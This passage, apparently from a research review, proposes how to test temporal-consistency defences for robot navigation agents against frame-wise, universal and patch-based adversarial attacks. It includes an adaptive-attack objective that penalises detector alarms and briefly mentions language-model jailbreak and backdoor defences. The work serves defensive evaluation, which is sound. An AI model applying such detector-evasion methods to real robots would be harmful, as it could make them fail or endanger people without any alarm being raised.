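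The same thing has happened to simpler defences, including the image filters in *ARB4WM*, which lost part of their benefit when attackers computed gradients through them. Attackers can adapt physical objects as well. *FlyTrap*, for example, attacks camera tracking with a physical object designed to satisfy consistency checks.

An adaptive attack may fail because it is badly designed, so its failure does not prove safety. An attacker who knows about the defence should do at least as well as one who does not, and a larger budget should never make the attack less effective. With an unlimited budget, the attack should nearly always succeed, since the attacker could black out the camera. If the attack fails any of these checks, it needs more work before its results can count as evidence for the defence. A mathematical guarantee would avoid this problem, but Wang and colleagues describe verification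 of embodied navigation as lacking any systematic approach.

### What researchers have tested on navigation agents

The survey by Wang and colleagues lists six representative defences for embodied navigation. One finds and removes adversarial patches in images, and another detects patches that look like natural objects. Both were developed for images in general, not for robots. A third defends against participants who corrupt the training of agents that learn jointly from many households' data. Two more deal with jailbreak prompts and hidden backdoors in language models. Only the sixth, Embodied Active Defense, gathers observations over time, and none of its tests involved a robot travelling to a goal.

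The researchers who designed attacks for navigation agents have not run such a test themselves. Ying and colleagues tested their universal patterns without any defence. Li, Jiang and colleagues argue that the haze-like noise in AdvNav resists standard preprocessing, but they report no experiment with a filter and leave adversarial training to future research. Li and colleagues also leave defences against their lighting attack to future work. Nobody else seems to have published a test of a temporal-consistency defence against any of these three attacks, although the search of recent preprints was limited and may have missed one.

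Wang and colleagues suggest monitoring robots while they run and requiring different kinds of input to agree, which would suit delayed data in particular. They also note that most studies use their own datasets, which makes even published results hard to compare.

### What a sufficient test would include

A convincing test would use navigation agents that take small steps, in buildings that were not in their training data. One should be a simple PointGoal agent, whose behaviour researchers understand well, and another should be a current model such as Uni-NaVid. The test should apply all three types of perturbation to each agent, first with an attacker who ignores the defence and then with one who knows it completely.

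The universal patterns of Ying and colleagues and the goal patch from *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attacks in Embodied Vision Navigation* are starting points for two of the types.

| Perturbation | Unaware attack | What the adaptive attacker adds |
|---|---|---|
| Frame-wise | PGD on each frame | Optimises several successive frames together, with the defence included in the gradient |
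| Universal | Reward UAP | Runs its training episodes with the defence switched on and penalises alarms |
| Scene-fixed | Patch on the goal object | Optimises over the viewpoints that the defended robot visits and keeps the false label the same in all of them |

For the universal pattern, the change is small. A robot with a defence is simply another policy with memory, $\pi_D$, so the attacker can look for the pattern that minimises

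$$J_\delta(\pi_D)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t A_t\Big],$$

where $A_t$ is 1 if the defence raises an alarm at step $t$ and 0 otherwise. A larger $\lambda$ makes the attacker more cautious. Alarms with a fixed threshold have no useful gradient, but the attacker can use a smooth approximation or a search like AdvNav's, which needs none. Delayed camera frames would be a useful addition, because they do not fit neatly into any of the three types.

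The attacker's settings also need tuning. Li and colleagues tried nine combinations of brightness range and step size for constant light, and the attack success rate on SPOC ranged from 51% to 60%. A defence tested against a poorly chosen combination could appear nine percentage points better than it is.

Defences should be tested over full episodes, running while the robot moves, because a filtered frame or a false alarm changes where the robot goes next. Recorded frames can't show this effect. The test should report success rate, SPL, collisions, the number of steps and when each alarm came. Franzmeyer and colleagues count an attack as worthless in any episode where the detector raises an alarm. That is reasonable for comparing attacks, but it overrates a robot's defence, because an alarm at step 60 doesn't help if the robot hit someone at step 40. The most informative figure is the share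 of episodes in which the robot fails or does harm before any alarm.

**Clean performance and false alarms.** Running the same clean episodes with and without the defence shows how much it worsens navigation when there is no attack. Some of these episodes should include people walking past, doors opening and lights going on and off. The designer should set the alarm threshold using buildings that are not in the test. Testers should count false alarms per episode and run many episodes. If a defence raises no alarms in 100 clean episodes, its true false-alarm rate could still be about 3%. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 clean episodes without an alarm.

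As a control, the tester should also run a version of the defence in which copies of the current frame replace the earlier frames. If this version works as well as the full defence, the protection comes from the extra network or the filtering, not from consistency over time.

**Repeated runs.** When success rates are near 50%, it takes about 770 episodes per agent to measure the difference between a defended and an undefended agent to within five percentage points. Fewer are enough if both agents attempt the same episodes and the evaluator compares their results episode by episode. The attacker should also compute each universal pattern and patch several times from different samples. If an attack searches by rerunning an episode, the unattacked agent should get the same number of runs.

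Results for individual buildings also matter. AdvNav's attack success rate on HAMT ranged from 34% to 70% in ten of the eleven buildings. In the eleventh it was 100%, but the rates for the four disturbances there (0%, 33%, 50% and 100%) suggest that HAMT normally completed only six of that building's instructions.

The core of this test is feasible in simulation. An undefended agent would be tested under five conditions: clean episodes, random noise and the three unaware attacks. A defended agent would be tested under the same five conditions and the three adaptive attacks. Running 770 episodes for each of the thirteen conditions would take about 10,000 episodes, or at most 5 million steps in Habitat. Franzmeyer and colleagues trained each of their learned attackers for 4 million steps, although steps take much longer when they require rendering an image and running a large model.
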